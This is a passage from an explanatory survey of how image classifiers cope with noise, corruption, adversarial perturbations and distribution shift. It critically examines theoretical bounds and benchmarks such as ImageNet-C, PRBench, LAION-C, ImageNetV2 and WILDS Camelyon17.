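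One part of the link holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ of an image's noisy copies, and μ is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With μ = 2.3% and σ = 0.25, that distance is 0.5. A few errors in noise therefore guarantee adversarial examples close to at least half of the noisy copies, but not close to the original image. For example, if the boundary is a sphere of radius 14.2 around the original, the nearest error is 14.2 away, but μ is still about 2.3% because the length of the noise varies a little around 13.9.

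Ford and colleagues conclude that research on adversarial examples and research on corrupted images address essentially the same problem, but their evidence supports this for noise, not for corruption in general. Training on adversarial examples made a CIFAR-10 network more accurate on noisy images, and training on noise gave some protection against attacks. But under the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for an ordinary one, and both kinds of training reduced accuracy in simulated fog. They also report that an MNIST network became more resistant to small attacks without becoming more accurate on noisy images.

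### A certificate that covers almost no noise

A certificate for a perturbation set S(x) guarantees that no change inside S(x) flips the answer, so the flip probability is at most the probability that the noise falls outside S(x). This bound can be useful when the input has few dimensions, but when it has many, the bound can be useless even though the certificate is true and the noise is harmless.

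If the noise in the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 inputs is reduced to σ = 0.01 per input, the boundary is 50 standard deviations away and the flip probability is about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵. It can be proved that no change shorter than 0.5 flips the label. But the typical length of the noise is 0.01 × 55.4 ≈ 0.55, and it varies so little that fewer than one draw in a hundred trillion is shorter than 0.5. The proof therefore covers practically none of the noise, and the upper bound it gives on the flip probability is practically 100%.

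A different classifier could have the same certificate and still fail under noise. If its decision boundary is a sphere of radius 0.52 around x, no change shorter than 0.5 flips its label, but almost every noise draw does.

The transition is abrupt. At σ = 0.0085, the noise has a typical length of 0.47, and the same certificate covers all but about one draw in a million. A buyer who reads "certified to radius 0.5" therefore needs to multiply the noise per input by the square root of the number of inputs and compare the result with the radius.

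### How often each kind of input occurs

Results around single inputs don't determine a classifier's overall failure rate, which also depends on the inputs it meets. Suppose the fog classifier fails on 0.1% of cases in settled weather and 5% in changeable weather. If 90% of hours inland are settled, its overall failure rate there is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

If settled and changeable hours are equally common on the coast, the rate is

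0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.55%.

That is more than four times as high, although the classifier treats every individual input exactly as it did before.

Software engineers call the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, built a method for neural networks on this idea. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate the probability wᵢ that the next input falls into cell i and the failure rate eᵢ inside that cell, and add up:

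overall failure rate = Σ wᵢ eᵢ.

The eᵢ count wrong answers rather than changes in the classifier's answer. Counting wrong answers requires knowing the correct label throughout each cell, so Zhao and colleagues make the cells smaller than the smallest distance between two data points with different labels.

They tried this on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The plain average of the cells' failure rates was 0.30%, but the weighted rate was 0.49%, because much of the data lay in the network's weak area near the boundary. They summarise their approach as "reliability = generalisability × robustness", but the weighted sum does not split into two such factors, because it depends on whether the fragile cells are also the common ones.

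Zhao and colleagues' estimates look too optimistic. They estimated a failure rate of 0.83%, but the network's error was 1.8% on the test data and 8.0% on a second, sparser dataset. They attribute the gap to the networks' robustness. But they assume that the data are a random sample from the operational profile, in which case the test error estimates the same quantity as their failure rate. A likelier cause is that, in cells that contain no data, they take the network's own majority answer as correct, so a cell that the network gets entirely wrong counts as free of failures.

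The method also becomes unworkable with many inputs. Dividing each of ten weather readings into 250 intervals gives about 10²⁴ cells. For CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 16 numbers and assessed only the 23,000 most common cells.

### Why no guarantee covers every shift

If the coast differs only in its mix of settled and changeable weather, the failure rate there cannot exceed 5%. This limit no longer holds if the inputs can also change within each kind of weather. The new population might then consist entirely of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so its error would be 100%, however low it was before.

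In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. One rule that fits all the photographs is to recognize the animal. Another is to recognize the animal and then reverse the answer if the pixel is yellow. More training photographs of this kind would not help the network choose between the rules, because they give different answers only when the pixel is yellow. They compare this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", which he defined as green until some future date and blue from then on. Every green emerald seen so far is evidence both that emeralds are green and that they are grue.

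Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption that ties the new population to the old one. The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns two labels, a source population S that supplied the training data, a target population T, and a set H of classifiers from which training picks one. For every classifier h in H,

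ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

- ε_T(h) is the error on the target population, which the airport's owner wants to know.
- ε_S(h) is the error on the source population, which ordinary test data estimate.
- ½ d(S, T) compares how often two classifiers disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target. It is the largest such difference for any pair in H.
- λ is the smallest total of source error and target error that any one classifier in H achieves.

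To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on the target, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most h*'s target error plus their rate of disagreement on the target. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. They can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) plus h*'s source error. The source and target errors of h* add up to λ, which gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ. If the inland error is 6%, the divergence term 10% and λ 4%, the coastal error is at most 20%.

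The divergence term needs no labels from the coast, only readings. But estimating it from m readings at each airport adds a correction of

4 √( (2v log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m ),

where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers in H are, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For linear classifiers of ten readings, v is 11. With a year of hourly readings from each airport and 95% confidence, the correction alone is 63 percentage points, even if one treats successive hours as independent.

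λ is harder still, because it depends on the target labels. Ben-David and colleagues assume that it is small. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that making the two samples look more alike can be insufficient if no classifier does well on both. In that case the source-trained classifier is bound to do badly: since source and target error add up to at least λ, a λ of 30% and an inland error of 6% mean a coastal error of at least 24%. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) rightly describes a large λ as an obstacle of this sort, but it treats a large divergence in the same way. A large divergence only makes the upper limit useless. The classifier may still work well.

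For example, the two rules for the photographs with the yellow pixel always agree on the training photographs and always disagree on the new ones, so ½ d(S, T) is 100% if H contains both rules. Aaronson and colleagues argue that the divergence is almost never small in the cases that matter in practice.

The bound can be just as uninformative about noise. If H includes a classifier that detects graininess and one that gives every image the same label, the two disagree on most noisy images and few clean ones, so the divergence is close to its maximum. The inequality at the start of this section may still show that noise adds at most two or three points of error. It is tighter because it compares each noisy input with its own clean original and concerns one classifier instead of every pair in H.

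### Features that have to stay the same

Aaronson and colleagues replace the small divergence with a different assumption. Suppose the correct rule uses at most k of n features, and training considers only rules that use at most k. The probability that the learned rule and the correct rule disagree then depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If the joint distribution of those features is the same in both populations, the error is the same too, and everything else can change arbitrarily. The number of training examples needed for an error of at most ε is of the order of

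(v + k log n) / ε,

apart from a logarithmic factor, where v is now the VC dimension of rules on k features. Because n enters only through its logarithm, searching among 1,000 features instead of 10 merely triples the second term.

The features in the learned rule must stay the same, as well as those in the correct rule. The rule that reverses its answer when a pixel is yellow depends on that pixel, so the guarantee doesn't cover it if the pixel changes. Preferring rules with few features helps exclude such rules. It also helps exclude "grue", which depends on the date as well as the type of stone.

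A coastal airport would hardly have exactly the same distribution of humidity as an inland one, so the exact version of the theorem is of little use there. A weaker version requires only that conditions common on the coast were not too rare inland. More precisely, any event in the relevant features with a probability of at least ε on the coast must have had at least r times that probability inland. The number of examples then grows by a factor of about 1/r. If no rule in the class is perfect, however, the limit on the target error becomes

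(opt + λ) / r + ε,

where opt is the lowest source error that any rule in the class achieves. With opt at 2%, λ at 4% and r at one tenth, this is more than 60%. An engineer can't check the assumption from the data either, since that requires knowing which features the correct rule uses.

Aaronson and colleagues also ran an experiment with US census data. They trained models to predict whether a Californian earned more than $50,000 and tested them on Texans, varying how many of 711 columns the model used. Accuracy in Texas (averaged over the two labels) peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 700. Accuracy on Californians held back from training stayed at about 87.5% throughout, so a test in California would not have revealed the loss. Some of the loss may come from how they prepared the data, because columns for categories found only in California were always zero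 in Texas. The researchers present the result as an association between sparsity and accuracy because they could not check the theorem's condition.

### Robust answers everywhere

Even without any shift, requiring every answer to be robust to worst-case changes within a fixed distance forces a classifier to give the same answer to everything, if its realistic inputs form one connected region. Hornischer (2025) proves this in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*. For example, suppose an airport wants every answer to stay the same when humidity changes by up to two points. If the classifier answers "poor" at 97%, it must also answer "poor" at 96%, then at 95%, and so on down to 20%.

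The argument fails if a gap separates the classes. Zhao and colleagues rely on such gaps, citing earlier findings that images with different labels are much farther apart than the changes used in robustness studies. But the gap in a finite dataset can shrink as more images are added. In their synthetic examples, the smallest distance between points with different labels was less than half as large in the denser dataset. The airport's "poor" and "good" labels have no gap between them, because visibility varies continuously across the 10-kilometre threshold.

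Hornischer's main theorem, which doesn't depend on distances, is that four plausible principles together rule out any decision boundary for trustworthy behaviour. Two of the principles are that trustworthy behaviour is robust and that a model which can be trusted when it gives an answer can also be trusted not to be tricked into giving it. One way out is to require only some margin, however small, around each input. He considers this too weak, since any network that answers "yes" when a continuous score exceeds a threshold satisfies it for that answer, however badly trained.

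He sees more promise in a probabilistic definition, under which an answer is robust if it survives random changes with a probability above some threshold, such as 70%. This avoids a sharp cut-off at a fixed distance. But if the noise varies smoothly from input to input, no classifier with a decision boundary can meet the standard at every input. Two nearly identical readings on opposite sides of the boundary have nearly the same chance of ending up "poor" after noise is added. To meet the standard, that chance would have to be above 70% for one and below 30% for the other. An airport that sets such a standard will always have some readings that fail it, so what matters in practice is how often they occur.

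## Experiments that add noise and corruption to test images

Experiments can measure how often a classifier encounters inputs it can't handle, which theory leaves open. In the simplest design, researchers degrade labeled test images in a controlled way and run the classifier again. Nothing else changes, so any loss of accuracy must come from the degradation. The weakness is that someone has to choose which degradations to include and how strong to make them.

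### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

The best-known experiments of this kind use ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions to its validation images and published the result as ImageNet-C:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise (as in poor light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (from bit errors).
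- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changed brightness.
- **Digital:** changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption comes in five levels of severity, ranging from barely altering a picture to destroying most of it. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because that would make a network seem more robust than it is. They supplied four other corruptions, such as rain or mud on the lens, for use during development.

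Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they divide a network's error by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the error under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error of a network f is

CE(c) = Σₛ E_f(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where both sums run over the five severities. For example, AlexNet's average error under Gaussian noise was 88.6%. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, had an error of about 71%, so its corruption error is 80%. The average over all 15 corruptions, called the mean corruption error, was 76.7% for ResNet-50.

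A network can lower this score just by being more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative version, which subtracts the clean error first:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ (E_f(s, c) − E_f(clean)) / Σₛ (E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)).

On this measure ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. They concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the apparent progress came mostly from higher overall accuracy.

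That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. The error rates in Hendrycks and Dietterich's appendix imply that corruption cut AlexNet's accuracy from 56.5% to about 21%, a loss of 35 points, and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 39%, a loss of 37 points. But AlexNet started with lower accuracy, so it lost a larger share. It kept 37% of its clean accuracy, while ResNet-50 kept 51%, which looks like real progress.

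Newer designs did better on both measures. ResNeXt-101, a larger network related to ResNet, had a mean corruption error of 62.2% and a relative mean corruption error of 80.1%. Evening out the contrast of each image before classifying it lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error only slightly, from 76.7% to 74.5%. Adding copies of the training photographs in the style of paintings and other pictures lowered it to 69.3%.

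The averages also depend on the mix of corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness with weights that approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but their benchmark weights all fifteen types equally. ResNet-50's error was about 32% under changed brightness and 77% under impulse noise, so its average error would differ greatly between images from an outdoor security camera and images sent over a faulty data link. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, also object that ImageNet-C contains seven kinds of noise and blur but no occlusions, translations or rotations.

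### Counting changed labels

The companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, uses much smaller changes and counts how often the label changes, whether or not it was right. For each photograph and each of ten perturbations, Hendrycks and Dietterich generated a sequence of more than 30 frames. In one sequence the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. In others it rotates, tilts, changes size, brightens or fills with snow. With m sequences of n frames, the flip probability is

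FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{ f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) },

where xᵢ,ⱼ is frame j of sequence i, and j runs from 2 to n. For noise, where the frames have no natural order, they compare each frame with the clean original instead of the previous frame. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate.

The networks were surprisingly unstable. When an image gradually changed size, ResNet-18 changed its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, or four to five times in 30 steps. Networks also rank differently on the two benchmarks. VGG-19, an older design, had a higher mean corruption error than ResNet-18 (88.9% against 84.7%) but a lower mean flip rate (66.9% against 72.8%).

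For noise, this flip probability is the one that Scher and Trügler estimate, averaged over a test set. It means something different for the other perturbations, because sliding a picture by one pixel involves no chance. The average also can't be applied to a single image, since a flip probability of 5% could mean that every image flips once in 20 draws, or that one image in 20 always flips and the rest never do. Looking up one image's own sequence helps little, because by the 3/N rule, 30 noisy copies without a flip only show that its flip probability is below about 10%. The benchmark's noise may also be very different from the noise in a particular camera.

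Dividing a classifier's flip probability by AlexNet's also hides how often its predictions change. ResNet-50's flip rates were similar for brightness (62%) and Gaussian noise (59%), but multiplying them by the AlexNet values in Hendrycks and Dietterich's appendix gives flip probabilities of about 3% and 14%.

### Small changes found in video

Both benchmarks use artificial changes, whereas video contains natural ones because the camera and the object move slightly between frames. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one frame from each of several thousand videos, along with up to ten frames on either side, or about 0.3 seconds each way. Neighbouring frames can look quite different if something moves fast, so four people reviewed more than 71,000 pairs and discarded about a fifth of them. This left 3,139 sets of similar frames in two datasets,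 ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.

Their measure counts a set as correct only if the classifier labels every frame in it correctly:

accuracy = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ max over b in S(aᵢ) of 1{ f(b) ≠ yᵢ },

where aᵢ is the chosen frame of video i and S(aᵢ) is the set of similar frames around it. This is a worst-case test over a perturbation set, but the set has only about 20 members, so the classifier can simply try them all.

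Shankar and colleagues report median drops of 16 points on the first dataset and 10 on the second, compared with accuracy on the chosen frames alone. The second figure seems too low, since the drops they list for individual networks on that dataset have a median of about 15. Human review reduced the best network's drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust only from 16.2 points to 14.6, so most of the errors occurred on frames that people considered nearly identical.

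Shankar and colleagues scored the classifier on the worst frame in each set, so a 15% drop doesn't mean that it fails on 15% of neighbouring frames. If each of 20 frames independently had a 0.8% chance of causing a new error, about 15% of the sets would contain at least one. Real frames are not independent, but the arithmetic helps explain why an earlier study by Gu and co-authors, which looked at one neighbouring frame at a time, found a loss of only about 3% at a similar distance in time. The single-frame loss matters more for a system that acts on one frame, and the worst-frame loss matters more for one that must never raise a false alarm during a video.

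Training on artificial corruptions did not reduce the drop in accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 15.0 and 13.2 percentage points on the two datasets, while versions trained with noise, blur or JPEG compression typically lost 15.6 and 16.6. Training on video frames raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the first dataset from 67.5% to 80.8%, but its drop was still 15.1 points. A network trained on adversarial examples had slightly smaller drops of 13.5 and 10.4 points, but it started from a much lower accuracy.

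### Noise and attacks on the same networks

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against adversarial attacks could also make a network's predictions more stable under ordinary image changes. The defence, adversarial logit pairing, penalizes a network for giving different outputs on an image and its attacked copy. It cut the average flip probability by 41% on a smaller version of ImageNet-P, although other researchers soon found attacks that defeated it.

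The largest comparison of this kind comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*. They trained 229 networks on seven image datasets, using ten network designs and 13 training methods, and tested them against both random noise and deliberate attacks. The most common defence in the comparison is adversarial training, which chooses the network's parameters θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ γ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

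L is the loss, a number that grows as the network becomes more wrong. For each training image, an attack searches for the change δ within the limit γ that raises the loss the most, and the network then learns to label the altered image correctly. The attack takes ten small steps, each in the direction that increases the loss, so it finds the worst change only approximately. Training for noise robustness is simpler because it replaces the search with a random draw of δ, which takes almost no computation. A more elaborate version draws 20 noisy copies and trains mainly on those with the highest loss.

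On CIFAR-10, a normally trained ResNet-18 labelled 94.85% of clean test images correctly. Under random noise that changed each colour value by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, it kept 97.64% of its correct answers. Under the strongest attack, its accuracy was 0%. The adversarially trained version labelled 83.83% of clean images correctly and kept 99.63% of its correct answers under the same noise. Under attack, it labelled 46.34% of images correctly.

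The adversarially trained network has better scores on both noise and attacks, but the two networks' noise scores aren't directly comparable. The noise score counts only images that the network labelled correctly before noise was added, which is 95% of the test set for the normal network and 84% for the adversarially trained one. The attack score counts all test images. A network can raise its noise score by mislabelling its most fragile images before noise is added, because they then drop out of the average.

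Multiplying the noise score by clean accuracy gives the share of all cases that the network classifies correctly both before and after the noise. Every row of the table uses uniform noise for the test.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Correct answers kept, noise 0.03 | Right before and after, noise 0.03 | Correct answers kept, noise 0.12 | Right before and after, noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
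| Normal | 94.85% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 47.07% | 44.6% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 70.48% | 66.4% |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.32% | 99.41% | 92.8% | 85.32% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial, standard | 83.83% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 94.85% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial, variant KL-PGD | 87.55% | 99.63% | 87.2% | 94.72% | 82.9% |

With small noise, normal training beats standard adversarial training by nine points. With noise of 0.12 it trails by 35. Noise training does best in the first case, and in the second the Gaussian version is level with standard adversarial training. KL-PGD, which uses a different loss to find its adversarial examples, does best under the larger noise. (The products slightly understate accuracy on noisy images, because noise can also correct errors.)

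Zhang, Wang and colleagues leave out the images a network gets wrong because an earlier program for computing such scores included them, which could raise a network's score when its wrong answer stayed the same. Counting these images as failures also fixes the problem, and gives the products in the table. One of the papers they cite in support recommends this instead, saying that the robustness of a wrongly classified image should be zero.

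PRBench also reports how many correctly classified images individually pass a threshold, which is closer to the duty officer's question about a single prediction. The normal network kept 97.64% of its correct answers on average, but its errors were concentrated in some images. It misclassified at least two of the 100 noisy copies for about one in ten correctly classified images, and more than ten copies for about one in twenty. With only 100 copies per image, the benchmark can't distinguish a flip probability of 1% from one of 0.1%.

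### Is robustness to noise free?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally makes classifiers robust to noise without targeting it, and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods that do. Their results support this well on the measure they use. Every adversarial method in their CIFAR-10 comparison kept over 99% of correct answers under small noise and over 93% under noise of 0.12. Training on Gaussian noise did not match these results, even when the test noise was also Gaussian.

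However, standard adversarial training made the classifier mislabel an extra 11% of clean images, and each pass through the training images took 30 seconds instead of 3. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how noisy the inputs will be. If the images come from a good camera, adversarial training would cause far more errors than the noise would.

Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) had earlier reached a nearly opposite conclusion in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*. They tested six changes to images: elastic distortion, wavy distortion, a large dot covering part of the image, Gaussian noise, blur and altered colour saturation. They set the strength of each change, and of an adversarial attack, so that it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 points. Then they retrained the network on one kind of change at a time and tested it on the others, using five datasets.

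Adversarial training made the networks worse on the natural changes, in some cases doubling the original loss. Training on natural changes helped against the attack. It recovered all 10 lost points on photographs of birds and cars, and reduced the loss to 2 or 3 points on two other datasets. Training on distortion and occlusion worked best, while training on Gaussian noise gave the least protection against other natural changes. Laugros and his co-authors had found that training on either adversarial or natural changes made no difference to performance on the other. Gulshad and colleagues say their results differ because they matched the strength of the changes.

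The conflict with PRBench comes partly from which images are counted. Gulshad and colleagues counted every test image, so their results include the loss of accuracy on clean images that adversarial training causes. PRBench's small-noise figures agree with theirs once every image is included. The kinds of change also differ, since PRBench added independent noise to each colour value, while a wavy distortion moves whole parts of the object. Ford and co-authors had already found that adversarial training helped with noise but hurt with fog and low contrast.

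The finding that natural changes protect against attacks needs more caution, because an attack that lowers an ordinary network's accuracy by only 10 points is weak. In PRBench, the attacks reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero, and a network trained on uniform noise did no better against the strongest of them.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, test the claim from another direction. Their method also trains on adversarial examples, but it finds them with a partly random search and gives less weight to those with the highest loss. The aim is to stop the network from concentrating on extreme cases that noise would hardly ever produce. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the results against standard adversarial training were:

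| | Standard adversarial training | Probabilistic adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.00% | 82.44% |
| Noise score at 0.1 | 95.26% | 95.53% |
| Noise score at 0.2 | 77.03% | 80.62% |
| Accuracy under a standard attack | 45.80% | 32.53% |

The new method gains 3.6 points under the heaviest noise but loses 13 under attack. This suggests that noise robustness isn't simply a by-product of resisting attacks, since the network that resists attacks better does worse under the heaviest noise. Still, the gain is small, and the methods are nearly level at noise of 0.1, so the suggestion that few engineers need a special method still holds for moderate noise.

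The noise scores again exceed clean accuracy, so they must exclude images that the network misclassified without noise. Multiplying the scores at 0.2 by clean accuracy gives 63.2% for standard adversarial training and 66.5% for the new method. Clean logit pairing, an older adversarial method in the same comparison, reaches 65.6%.

### When a corruption stops being new

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted ImageNet-C to test networks on corruptions they had never seen, so they asked researchers not to train on those corruptions. This rule was workable while most networks learned from ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many later networks learned from LAION, a huge and largely unfiltered collection of web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed pictures. A network trained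 on LAION may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it has already learned from such pictures, in which case its score isn't evidence that it can cope with unfamiliar corruptions.

Li and colleagues responded by inventing six distortions so odd that they should be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of which is another picture of similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts horizontal strips and colour channels.
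- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** pastes patches of other images on top.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

The researchers applied each distortion at five intensities to ImageNet photographs, which they grouped into 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair. They then tested 58 vision models on the resulting benchmark of about 131,000 images.

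To check that the new benchmark's distortions were less familiar than those in ImageNet-C, the paper compared image features computed by a separate network. The distance from LAION's features was about 70 for the new benchmark and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The paper also notes that models did worse on the new distortions. This is weaker evidence, because an image can be hard to classify without being unfamiliar. Even a familiar kind of blur can make an image unrecognizable if it is strong enough.

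Scores on the new benchmark also distinguished models more clearly. Across nine models trained on LAION, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other benchmarks of unfamiliar images. The models scored so similarly on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C that the better ones were hard to tell apart.

#### People against models

Li and colleagues had 19 students classify distorted images in a dark laboratory, in 11,400 trials altogether. The students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers compared the best person with the best model for each distortion. The two did about equally well on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The best model did far better on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard.

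Only a few years earlier, people had easily outperformed networks on distorted images. The comparison probably does not make the models look better than they are, because each person saw about 20 images per distortion and intensity on average, and choosing the highest of 19 such noisy scores tends to favour people. But a different set of distortions could change which side does better. Li and colleagues selected these six and set the top intensity of each so that either people or one particular model did no better than chance.

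The models also made different mistakes from people. Agreement between the errors of people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means that two observers err on exactly the same images. Li and colleagues suspect that models use clues such as the background. Even when a model is as accurate as people, they may not be able to understand or predict its errors.

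Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that accept images and text, and report that the benchmark was a serious challenge for both. Those results are weak evidence about the multimodal models of late 2026.

#### The fine-tuning check

Low scores would mean little if the distortions had erased the objects. To rule this out, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large model trained on LAION, using more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions.

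| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Average accuracy on the six distortions rose from 57% to 88%, so most of the distorted images still contained enough information to identify the object. Accuracy on undistorted images barely changed.

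The same experiment shows that whether a corruption is a distribution shift depends on the model's training data. The test images were identical before and after the extra training, but they came from a population unlike the training data only for the first model. Similarly, a blurred photograph is a shift for a network trained only on sharp photographs, but not for one trained on images from the web, which include blurred ones.

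A high score on ImageNet-C is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the network was trained on. It may still be good news for a buyer whose cameras produce exactly those kinds of blur and noise, however the network learned to handle them. But it is weak evidence of how the network will handle other corruptions. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mintun and co-authors, who found that training tricks for ImageNet-C worked well only because they resembled its corruptions. The distortions in LAION-C could also become familiar to networks. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on the dataset, but they have published it online, so it may end up in the next collection of web images.

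## Comparing accuracy across real datasets

Artificial corruptions don't show how well a classifier works when its inputs change in ways nobody designed. To measure that, researchers train the classifier on data from one population, then compare its accuracy on held-out data from that population with its accuracy on data from another, such as a different hospital or a later year. The owner of the coastal airport could do this with a few months of readings and visibility records from the coast, without knowing in advance how the two airports differ. But real populations usually differ in many ways at once, so if accuracy drops, she can't tell why from the comparison alone.

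### ImageNet collected a second time

Accuracy can drop even between two datasets that are meant to be the same. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They used Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period to the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image. The new set, ImageNetV2, has ten photographs for each of the 1,000 classes.

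Every network did worse on it, by roughly 10 to 14 percentage points. ResNet-152, for instance, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. Chance can't explain this, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is about one point.

Researchers had reused the old test set for almost ten years while tuning their networks, so overfitting to it was another possible explanation for the drop in accuracy. Overfitting should have made the newest networks lose the most, but AlexNet, from 2012, lost 12.5 points and the best network lost 10.7, and the ranking of the networks barely changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new photographs are slightly harder for networks, though they can't exclude a kind of overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy by the same amount.

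They also showed how easily difficulty can change. From the same pool of candidates they assembled two more test sets, again with correct labels:

| Test set | Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only images that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected images per class | 93% | +2.1 points |

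The choice among these rules changes accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the difference between the best and worst convolutional networks since AlexNet. The choice of rule does not fully explain the original drop, because workers selected the old images about as often (71%) as the matched new ones. But with only about ten workers per image, each image's share is noisy. Some poor photographs probably got into the new set because they happened to be shown to lenient workers, so the two sets may match less well than the percentages suggest.

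### A hospital outside the training data

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with larger shifts of the kind that occur in practice, such as wildlife cameras in new places and satellite images from later years. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, is about detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. It uses ten tissue slides from each of five Dutch hospitals, on which pathologists had marked the tumours. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into about 450,000 small square patches. The classifier has to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. Half of the patches do, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

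Koh and colleagues trained a network on data from three hospitals, used data from a fourth to choose the training settings, and ran the final test on data from a fifth. They picked the fifth because its patches looked the most different. They trained the same network ten times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the network's starting values.

| Source of the test patches | Patches | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the ten runs |
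|---|---|---|---|
| The three training hospitals | 33,560 | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
| Fourth hospital | 34,904 | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| Fifth hospital | 85,054 | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

Accuracy at the fifth hospital was 22.9 points lower than at the training hospitals. To check whether part of that gap arose because its patches are harder for any classifier, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which closed about half of the gap. At least that much of the gap therefore came from the classifier's unfamiliarity with the hospital's slides rather than from harder patches.

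The 93.2% figure is also somewhat inflated. The test patches from the training hospitals come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so the network was trained on tissue from the same patients. Some of the 22.9-point drop may therefore come from testing on new patients, which would also lower accuracy within one hospital.

Hospitals differ in how they stain tissue, which scanners they use and which patients they treat. A new hospital changes all of these together, so comparing accuracy between hospitals cannot show which difference made the fifth hospital unfamiliar. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that altered the colours deliberately. It identified staining as the main difference and found that varying the colours during training can close the gap on similar data.

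A pathologist can't use the 70.3% to judge how far to trust the network on a particular patch either, because it may be nearly always right about some kinds of tissue and no better than chance on others.

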